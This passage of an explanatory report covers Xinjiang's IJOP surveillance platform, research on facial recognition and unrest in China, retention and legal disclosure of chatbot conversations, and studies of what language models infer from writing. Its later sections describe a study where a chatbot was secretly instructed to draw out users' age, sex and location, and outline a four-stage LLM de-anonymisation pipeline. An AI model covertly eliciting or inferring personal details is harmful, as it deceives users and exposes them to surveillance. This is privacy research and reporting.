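Officials still had some discretion, and the outcome could depend on a person's occupation as well as on the data. The platform attached tags to people, and the committee told each prefecture to choose a measure according to the tags' weight and to treat groups whose members had many tags more harshly. But if a check turned up nothing, a public employee could settle the matter with the employer and sign a written guarantee, and a student would receive "criticism and education guidance".

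In another bulletin, officials ordered that almost 2 million people in Xinjiang who used the phone app Zapya be screened for links to terrorist groups. A further bulletin lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. The platform had located 75 of them in China, and officials were to find and investigate as many as possible.

### The Chinese government's account

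The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". In a statement to the Guardian, its embassy in London said that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational centres to prevent terrorism. It said that trainees learned Mandarin, job skills and law, could go home regularly and enjoyed full personal freedom. It also said that thousands of terrorist incidents had occurred between the 1990s and 2016, but none in the three years since the measures began. In March 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

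The government did face violence. Riots in Xinjiang's capital killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them from China's Han majority, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several cities from 2013. The claim about trainees' freedom is much harder to believe, because the leaked camp manual requires staff to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes and keep people for at least a year. James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the papers matched every official template he had seen.

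The platform's rules don't fit the government's stated purpose well either. Human Rights Watch found some rules about extremism, such as an instruction to look for violent videos, but most of the flagged behaviour had no clear connection with terrorism. The absence of attacks after 2016 is hard to check because the government controls information about violence in the region. Even if there were none, that doesn't show that the people in the camps were dangerous, since detaining a large enough part of almost any population would probably prevent some crimes.

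### Simple rules and a very large staff

Experts disagree about how much of this was AI. Mulvenon described the IJOP to ICIJ as a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgment. Human Rights Watch thought that much of the platform ran on simple conditional statements ("if a, then b"), as in the example of the borrowed car, and that it might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised.

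Human Rights Watch's view has better support because it is based on the app's code, although the central system may have done more than the app reveals. AI certainly handled some narrower tasks. For example, the app used facial recognition from the Chinese company Face++ to check whether a person matched an identity photo. But officers still visited the suspects, judged their explanations and took them away.

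If checking each of the 24,412 people on the week's list took four hours, the work would occupy about 2,440 officials for a 40-hour week. Xinjiang could easily supply them, since it had sent out 200,000 people for home visits alone. Guarding the 15,683 people who entered the camps that week would have taken far more work, which the app did not reduce.

The party therefore still needed human helpers, but the platform made them easier to control. Supervisors could use the app to assign tasks and score officials on their performance, and the app logged officers' locations when they submitted information. If a clerk lost a file, a supervisor would notice the unfinished task. The party also detained officials it considered disloyal. One official reported that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that their eyes were red. Control was still imperfect, and the bulletin contains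 complaints about "mediocre handling" of cases.

Some of the more ambitious technology was still only planned. In 2017 the state-owned company that built the IJOP opened a laboratory in Urumqi, the regional capital, where police researchers hoped to predict people's behaviour from data about whom they met and where they went. Human Rights Watch could not establish how much the platform used such methods. It was also unclear whether the IJOP exchanged data with police systems elsewhere in China. Officers could record that a missing person "has left Xinjiang", which suggests that the platform could not track people outside the region.

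As far as the app shows, the platform also made little use of what people wrote to each other. Officers checked phones for banned software, web addresses and videos. A simple rule is enough to detect WhatsApp on a phone, but not to interpret a conversation. A state that added a language model to the same system could search private messages for dissent, as Amodei fears.

Using an AI model to read people's communications might reveal less than the authorities hoped. Many former residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything substantial to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. A model also would not fix errors in the records. If a phone was registered in someone else's name, the model could still attribute its messages to the wrong person.

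### Whether facial recognition reduced unrest

Xinjiang went further than the rest of China, but police elsewhere were building systems with similar basic designs. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps a government stay in control or whether police buy it because it looks modern.

The paper "AI-tocracy" uses data on 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports. It also uses 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition software, found among nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one of them, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

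The economists first asked whether unrest led police to buy more of this software. In simplified form, their model is

AI(i, t+1) = β × Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + controls + error

AI(i, t+1) is how much AI the police in prefecture i bought per inhabitant in the quarter after the unrest. α(t) removes the effect of anything that affected all of China in that quarter, and γ(i) removes lasting differences between prefectures. The estimate of β was about 0.20, so an increase of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation in purchases. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more just after it, which suggests that police were reacting to unrest.

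Some local problem, such as a wave of factory closures, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used weather to predict unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may determine whether a city's residents protest too, but it presumably doesn't directly affect police software purchases. A statistical procedure selected the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, alone or combined with each other and with whether there was unrest elsewhere that day. Using only the unrest that these factors predicted, the economists found a larger effect, about 0.35 to 0.38. Weather by itself did not predict purchases, as one would expect if it affected them only through unrest.

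Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder. Places with more unrest buy more facial recognition, so a direct comparison could make the software look as if it causes protests. The economists instead compared how prefectures responded to weather that favours unrest:

Unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × Weather + β₃ × (Weather × AI) + other terms

AI is the total facial recognition the police had bought up to the previous quarter, and β₃ measures how far it weakens the effect of the weather on unrest. The weather's effect, β₂, was 0.92, and β₃ was −0.23. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest was therefore about a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference.

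The estimated reduction of a quarter has a standard error of 0.115, so the true reduction could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about half. Adding a control for population makes the result somewhat stronger.

Police did not buy the software at random, and a well-run local government might both buy AI and prevent unrest in other ways. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. Past unrest and police hiring did not explain the result either. But a police chief determined to prevent protests may both buy facial recognition and visit known organisers more often, and those visits would not appear in the contracts.

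Only about a quarter of the events counted as "unrest" were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The findings also apply less to Xinjiang than to other places, because the main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of Xinjiang's police AI contracts. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability is mainly due to AI.

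The paper gives some evidence that software can replace police staff. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks rather than on patrol. But Xinjiang relied on a vast staff at about the same time. The reduction in staff probably depends on what a government wants to do, because picking a face out of a crowd takes less labour than questioning and imprisoning a large part of the population.

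The purchases also helped the companies that made the software. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression in one place could therefore fund better technology elsewhere, including for other police forces.

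### Why exposure did not stop the programme

The leaks from Xinjiang revealed far worse abuses than the leaked tape that helped to bring down Peru's government within months, but the Chinese Communist Party stayed in power. Exposure did force it to acknowledge the camps, which officials had tried to keep secret. Xinjiang's governor did so only in October 2018, calling them vocational institutions, after researchers had published satellite images and witnesses had spoken out. Some foreign companies also withdrew. The American company Thermo Fisher Scientific announced in February 2019 that it would stop selling DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police.

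Nobody in China except the party could act on the information. The Ministry of Public Security answers only to the party, the courts are not independent, and China had no equivalent of Channel N to broadcast the documents. People in Xinjiang could rarely find out why the platform had flagged them, let alone appeal.

They did know that it was happening to others. Tursunay Ziavdun, a Uyghur woman who spent 11 months in a camp, recalled that people who met in 2017 greeted each other with surprise at still being there. McMillan and Zoido argued that protest depends on this kind of shared knowledge, but in Xinjiang it was not enough, because contact with the wrong person could put someone on a list. Uyghurs also make up less than 1% of China's population, so even if all of them had resisted together, the party would still have had the support or acquiescence of most of the country.

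## Chatbot conversation archives and who can open them

Chatbot companies get text directly from their users, who type it in themselves, whereas police in Xinjiang gathered much of their data at checkpoints and on home visits. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that over a billion people use its models each week.

People often reveal more to a chatbot than in a web search. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, contrasts a search for "symptoms headache nausea" with a chatbot message in which the same person adds that the symptoms have lasted three weeks, his wife doesn't know, and he can't afford a specialist until next month. A Stasi officer would have needed an informer close to the family to learn that much.

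### What the companies keep

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared the rules of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, which together received about 95% of visits to AI chatbot websites at the start of 2026. His comparison covers what the companies allow themselves to do, according to their privacy policies, help pages and on-screen notices. He did not try to check what happens inside their systems.

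All five companies train models on consumers' conversations by default, and all five reserve the right to let people read them. Users can usually opt out of training, but on at least two of the services a single click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation. The rules on storage differ:

- OpenAI removes a ChatGPT conversation from the account as soon as the user deletes it, and from its systems within 30 days, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it.
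- Anthropic stores Claude conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days if the user agrees to training, though the user can still delete them earlier.
- Google can keep a Gemini conversation that a human reviewer has read for up to three years after the user deletes it.

Many chatbots also have a memory, a store of facts the user has mentioned and preferences the software has inferred. It is far smaller than the conversations it draws on, but it could be more useful to someone seeking leverage over the user, because the software has already picked out what is distinctive about them. The companies are also starting to collect data from outside conversations. In August 2026 OpenAI announced Computer History, an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*.

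In a British study that Christakis cites, 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots.

### Advertising based on conversations

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on the free tier and the low-cost Go tier. Personalised advertising is on by default. If the user also has memory switched on, OpenAI draws on past conversations and stored memories to choose the advertisements.

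Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses conversations more widely. Since December 2025 it has used what people tell its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose which posts and advertisements they see across its services. This includes some conversations through its smart glasses, Axios reports. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, politics, religion and some other sensitive topics to personalise advertisements. To exclude political conversations, its software presumably has to identify them, so Meta could find them if it wanted to use them for something else.

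Advertisers don't need to see any of this data. All five companies in Christakis's comparison promise in some form not to sell user data, and he considers the promises genuine. Pistor described this arrangement, in which a company sells the use of its predictions and keeps control of the data.

Advertising is also the most common way chatbot companies use their archives to influence individuals. It is a weak form of power, since users can ignore the advertisements, and it may change the companies more than the users. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, told Axios that the more a system knows about someone, the more easily it can ask for further private details in a way that feels natural. A company that earns money from those details has a reason to build such a system.

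### The two orders about ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and a court later merged the case with similar ones. In May 2025, an order in the litigation required OpenAI only to keep users' conversations. A second order, six months later, concerned a different set of conversations and required OpenAI to hand over 20 million. Press accounts often confuse the two orders. For example, TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* describes an order in May 2025 to hand over more than 20 million deleted logs.

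| | Preservation order | Production order |
|---|---|---|
| First issued | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| What OpenAI had to do | Keep logs it would otherwise have deleted | Give the plaintiffs a sample of logs without names |
| Conversations covered | Most consumer conversations from April to September 2025 | 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024 |
| Outcome | The duty to keep new logs mostly ended on 26 September 2025 | A district judge upheld it on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI complied |

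The preservation order overrode OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule, so the company had to keep deleted conversations even from users who had no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not apply to large business customers, universities, or companies whose contracts forbid OpenAI to store anything. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

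The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also continue preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed website domains, mostly those of small news sites. An archive holder cannot guarantee deletion, because a court may order it to keep any copy it still has.

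According to OpenAI, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, far more than the 20 million the court ordered the company to produce. The publishers wanted to find out whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the transcripts were unrelated to their claims. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this argument because the sample was also relevant to damages and to OpenAI's fair use defence. She noted that OpenAI kept tens of billions of such logs.

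District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he called users' interest in privacy "sincere" but thought three safeguards protected it: the sample's small size, the removal of identifying information, and a protective order that restricts what the plaintiffs may do with the logs. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose telephones the government taps, because the users had voluntarily sent their words to OpenAI. The removal of identifying information is the least certain safeguard, since someone who tells a chatbot about his employer, town and divorce may be easy to recognise even without his name.

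Anthropic produced five million conversations in a similar case brought by music publishers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that a court forced Anthropic to do so, but OpenAI says Anthropic was willing.

Opponents in a lawsuit can also ask for one person's chatbot history, and disclosing it is likely to hurt that person more than disclosing a sample without names. A teenager known in court records as R.K.C. sued four social media companies, claiming their platforms had contributed to addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) takes this account from a Washington Post investigation, which found chatbot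 conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. A lawyer at a firm involved in the case said R.K.C.'s messages did not affect the outcome.

### What police need before they can read a conversation

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant from a judge to search someone's papers. The *third-party doctrine* weakens this protection for information that people voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), about bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about dialled telephone numbers. The Court reasoned that customers who reveal information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on.

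The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that they needed one. It reasoned that such records reveal a great deal about a person's life, and that Carpenter had not really volunteered them, because a phone reports its location whenever it is on. The majority called its decision narrow and did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*.

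Chatbot conversations don't fit neatly with either phone location records or bank records. They can reveal even more than location records, but people choose what to type, and most could manage without a chatbot more easily than without a phone. The comparison that most favors users is email. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails and compared the email provider to a post office. But a post office carries letters to somebody else, while a chatbot company's own system processes the message and answers it. A prosecutor could argue that this is more like giving information to a bank.

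Police generally go through formal channels. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. As examples of legal process, OpenAI gives a search warrant for conversations and a subpoena, which is easier to get, for account details. The counts below come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, the equivalent report for late 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page.

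| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for conversations and files | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests for content have grown about elevenfold in eighteen months, but from a very low base. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, roughly one for every ten million of ChatGPT's 800 million-plus weekly users. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists two content requests covering eight accounts in the same six months. Anthropic received no requests of any kind in the previous six months.

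These figures leave out several other ways governments can get personal data. US law lets companies report national security demands only in broad ranges, and OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249 requests. Police who seize a phone can read the conversations on it without asking the company. Governments can also buy some kinds of personal data from commercial sellers.

A single request can also cover people the police have not yet identified. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes "reverse searches", in which police give a company the text of a prompt and ask who typed it. In one US case, a person shared some ChatGPT prompts in an anonymous chat with an undercover officer, and the government used them to identify that person. The request was narrow and helped solve a serious child-safety case. A government could use the same method to find everyone who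 had asked about organising a strike, and this would appear in the table as one request.

### *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, a company executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, learned in 2025 that he was the target of an investigation. He used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. In November 2025 FBI agents searched his home with a warrant and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude.

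In *United States v. Heppner*, the defendant's lawyers tried to keep prosecutors from reading the documents. They invoked attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communication with a lawyer to get legal advice, and the work product doctrine, which protects material that a lawyer or the lawyer's agents prepare for a case. Rakoff (2026) rejected both claims.

Judge Jed Rakoff found that Claude is not a lawyer, which alone defeated the claim of privilege. The conversations were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had sought legal advice, but ruled against him on this too. The work product claim failed because the lawyers had neither written the reports nor asked for them.

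Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) calls it an overstatement to conclude, as some commentators did, that using AI for legal matters automatically destroys privilege. The opinion supports Venable, because Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. Other judges are free to disagree with Rakoff. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* mentions *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a ruling that did protect work product made with AI.

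Rakoff also did not have to decide whether the government needs a warrant to take conversations from an AI company, because the agents had a warrant, Heppner's lawyers did not challenge it, and the documents came from his home rather than from Anthropic. Privilege and the Fourth Amendment are separate protections. A love letter, for instance, is not privileged, but police still generally need a warrant to search a house for it.

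One passage may still influence later cases. Citing Stein's ruling on the 20 million logs, Rakoff wrote that AI users have no "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a platform that keeps them in the normal course of business. This seems harsher than Stein's view, since he took users' privacy seriously enough to rely on three safeguards. If judges repeat Rakoff's version in cases about warrants, prosecutors will find it easier to apply the third-party doctrine to chatbots.

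### When companies go to the police

AI companies also report users on their own initiative. OpenAI uses software to find conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour, and staff can review what it flags. If the reviewers see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company may contact the police.

OpenAI told the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. Local police found that he had also sent her anonymous messages. Zhou pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation, TechSpot reports. TechRadar describes a later case in which Anthropic's system flagged a Florida woman's Claude conversations and the company contacted the police, who charged her. She had reportedly used Claude like a diary, unaware that staff could read what she wrote.

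AI companies seem to report child abuse far more often than threats. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse material, and received 794 government requests of all kinds. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material when they find it. Anthropic uses software to compare uploads with known abuse images and other programs to detect new ones, according to its *Transparency Hub*.

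Companies can already check vast numbers of messages for known images with a limited staff. Recognising a known image is easier than judging whether a person is disloyal, but the procedure would be similar. Software would flag an account, a few people would review it, and the police would take over from there. A government that wanted to find dissidents could demand that the company change what the software looks for.

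People would also be harmed if chatbot companies never reported users to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose user had described gun violence to ChatGPT. Staff discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold for reporting and only banned the account. In February 2026 the user killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It later loosened its reporting criteria and said it would have reported the account under the new ones.

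Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings, since the police had dealt with the shooter before. A lower threshold will probably prevent some attacks, but it will also send police to people who were writing a crime novel or venting after an argument. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's threshold is reasonable, because the company has not said how often it reports threats.

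### Employees and hackers

An archive holder's policies do little to stop an employee who ignores them. According to US prosecutors, Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, looked up the email address and phone number behind an anonymous account that criticised the Saudi royal family. He received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running, looked at the data of more than 6,000 accounts in about six months of 2015, though his job did not require it.

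Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes.

The harm to users is harder to trace. In 2018 Saudi authorities arrested Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker who had run an anonymous satirical account, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. His family believes the data from Twitter identified him, but this is unproven.

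Alzabarah alone looked at about fifteen times as many accounts as OpenAI disclosed to governments through its published process in the second half of 2025. He mostly obtained details such as phone numbers and internet addresses, which are enough to find a person but reveal little about what the person thinks. An employee with the same access to a chatbot archive could take years of private conversations. The employee could also use a language model to search them for the foreign government's critics, without needing a list of names from that government.

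Outsiders can sometimes get into these archives without an insider's help. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database on the open internet with no password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations, and DeepSeek secured it after Wiz raised the alarm. Neither incident is known to have led to blackmail. But a thief who copies an archive is not bound by the limits that Stein relied on in the copyright case, and others can then copy it from the thief.

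### How access could turn into control

No chatbot company is known to have used its archive to govern anyone. The companies collect the data and use software to process it for limited purposes such as training, safety and advertising, but outside institutions can still correct them. For months OpenAI fought the court order to produce 20 million logs, but it lost and complied. In Dahl's terms, the court had power over OpenAI, even though OpenAI held an archive of a billion people's conversations.

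The small number of police requests is good evidence against mass surveillance through this channel. It is much weaker evidence against blackmail, because 84 accounts would be enough to cover many of the key people someone like Montesinos needs to control. Blackmailers and their victims also have reasons to keep quiet, so cases could exist without outsiders knowing.

Access would become much more dangerous if governments no longer had to ask about one case at a time. A law could require companies to search every conversation for a political topic, or to give an agency a permanent connection to the archive. Routine gag orders would add to the danger, because users could no longer contest a request before the company answered it. Anthropic promises to notify users of government requests unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency, and OpenAI makes a similar promise for civil cases in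 its April 2026 rules.

The company's leaders could also turn the archive against their critics. A chief executive who wanted to read a senator's conversations today would probably need engineers to fetch them and security staff to ignore the search, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. An AI system with access to the archive could do the search without involving them. Twitter's managers were able to stop Alzabarah because he worked for them, but they would have had a harder time stopping their chief executive.

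## What AI can infer about a person from their writing

*Inference* means using what a person wrote or did to work out facts they never stated. If it works well, a company that holds an archive of chatbot conversations could learn things that users deliberately left out of their messages, and people who post under false names could reveal who they are.

### Facebook likes

Researchers could infer private traits before language models existed, using much cruder data than conversations. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used records of the Facebook pages and posts that 58,466 American volunteers had Liked. They condensed 55,814 different Likes into at most 100 numbers per person, then fitted formulas that predicted traits the volunteers had disclosed in surveys, tests or their profiles.

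The formulas correctly distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases and gay men from straight men in 88%. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied mostly on popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, each of which was a weak clue.

The 88% is the chance that the formula, given one gay man and one straight man, rates the gay man as more likely to be gay. Picking gay men out of a whole population is harder. A test with this score might correctly identify 80% of gay men and wrongly flag 20% of straight men. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, so about 15% of the men flagged would be gay. Kosinski and colleagues warned that even a wrong prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life.

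The method also needed data on many people whose traits the researchers already knew. A government that wanted to find dissidents this way would first have needed a large sample of known dissidents.

### Traits in Reddit comments

Language models don't need such a sample, because they have already learned many associations from their training text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commenter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

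For the main experiment, the researchers read 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. They recorded up to eight attributes of each user, including age, income and place of birth, and then asked nine models to guess them. GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that was right 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex, and was 86.2% for location.

These figures measure how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers, since nobody asked the Reddit users for the true answers. Staab and colleagues also chose comments from forums likely to reveal personal details and left out attributes they were unsure of. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could read clues about as well as a careful human, but not that it could guess the income of someone who left no clues.

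The models' savings in money and time were larger than any gain in skill over human readers. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time. The researchers spent about 112 hours on the profiles, so a model would need roughly half an hour.

Even after a commercial tool had removed place names, organisations, dates and similar details from the text, GPT-4 inferred the writer's location correctly about 55% of the time. The tool left in clues such as regional slang.

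A company that runs a chatbot can also have it ask questions to draw out personal details missing from a user's writing. Staab and colleagues secretly instructed a chatbot to find out users' age, sex and where they lived during friendly conversation. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, and the researchers told the simulated users not to reveal these details. The chatbot still guessed 59% of them correctly. Real people could be more or less guarded than these simulated users.

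### Traits and views in chatbot histories

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how well an AI model could infer people's age group, gender and country from their ChatGPT histories. They paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their complete histories and knew the correct answers for each person. They removed messages in which people described themselves outright and gave the rest to Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download. They measured its performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses cases and when it wrongly claims them. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a history held most of the clues to country and gender.

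The errors followed stereotypes. Llama misidentified half of the women as men, partly because it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male. It guessed the wrong country for about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians, often choosing the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify the age group of anyone over 45.

This is far worse than GPT-4's 97.8% accuracy in inferring the sex of Reddit users. The studies used different models, but they also tested them differently. Staab and colleagues counted only people whose sex a human reader could work out, whereas Zaman and Garimella made the model guess for everyone after removing the most obvious clues. Anyone holding an archive of complete conversations would have those clues, since 34.5% of the messages in the original histories contained personal information.

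A ruler would usually care more about people's political views than about their age. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on 3,511 Debate.org users who had named their party and 1,992 Reddit users who were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. OpenAI's GPT-4o guessed each writer's party from separate texts and rated its confidence in each guess. For each person, the researchers took the majority of the most confident guesses.

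GPT-4o inferred people's political leaning from their writing on non-political subjects with an F1 of 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Discussions of religion were more revealing than discussions of sport or films. References to Tesla or Taylor Swift also helped, because both have become politicised. The Reddit result probably overstates how well the method works, since people who win approval in a partisan forum are easier to classify than a voter who agrees with each party about half the time.

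Chatbots may also read too much into one opinion. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a scripted user made four statements expressing a view on a single political topic, then asked the chatbot to place the user on a scale from 0 to 10. The chatbots treated the statements as evidence of a general political identity. But someone who wants higher taxes may still oppose abortion, so a ruler who used these inferences to list opponents would include some supporters.

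Personality seems harder to infer. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained a model on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. The model was at most 60% accurate on traits such as agreeableness, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). Someone who used such a model to adapt arguments to each user's personality would often get the personality wrong.

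The memories that chatbots store also contain inferences. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same four countries and found personal health information in 21% of them. ChatGPT had created over 95% of the memory entries without the user explicitly asking. It also tended to record passing symptoms as permanent diagnoses, so anyone who read only the memory could wrongly conclude that a user had an illness.

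### Linking anonymous accounts to real people

*De-anonymisation* means linking an account or record without a name to a real person. Chatbot companies often know their users' names already, so it matters more to someone who has only public posts or logs with the names removed. Saudi Arabia bribed a Twitter employee to look up the person behind an anonymous account. A government that could identify critics from their posts would not need help from inside the company.

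Older methods required tidy data. In a well-known case, researchers matched anonymous film ratings from Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, did something similar with ordinary text, in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model summarises an account's posts into facts about the writer, such as a city, a profession and hobbies.
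2. **Search.** Software converts the summaries into numbers and finds the candidates whose summaries are most similar.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the closest candidates in detail and picks one, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The system estimates how likely each match is to be right and discards the doubtful ones.

The last stage sets the trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of the people it could have found that it identifies correctly. A more cautious system makes fewer mistakes but finds fewer people.

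The researchers needed test cases with known answers, and they didn't want to identify people who wanted to stay anonymous. So they took users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the names and links, and tried to match the accounts to the profiles again. In two other tests, they split Reddit users' comments in half and treated the halves as separate accounts.

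| What the system had to match | Accounts to match | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% |
| Reddit users' comments in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% |
| Reddit users' comments from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third |

A method adapted from the Netflix work found almost nobody. Recall was low in the film forums because the system had only opinions about films to work with, and nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both halves of the data. Recall depended heavily on how much people wrote. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

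Larger crowds give some protection, though less than one might hope. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results, in which N is the number of candidates:

Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

The rate therefore falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the crowd. Extending the line to East Germany's 16 million people gives about 34%, but that is a far larger crowd than any the researchers tested.

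Lermen and colleagues also tried the technique on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The researchers gave profiles of 33 of these scientists to an AI agent (a system that takes actions with tools) that could search the web. It named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but could not fully verify them. On other profiles, a similar search cost between $1 and $4 per person.

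This is some reason to doubt that removing identifying information, one of Judge Stein's safeguards for the 20 million ChatGPT logs, will keep users anonymous. But the scientists had described research that they had also published, and most ChatGPT users have no such public record. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are also unusually easy to find. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for people who try to hide their identity.

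In the three tests in the table, everyone had a match among the candidates. In a real search many people won't. If π is the share of accounts that have a match, then

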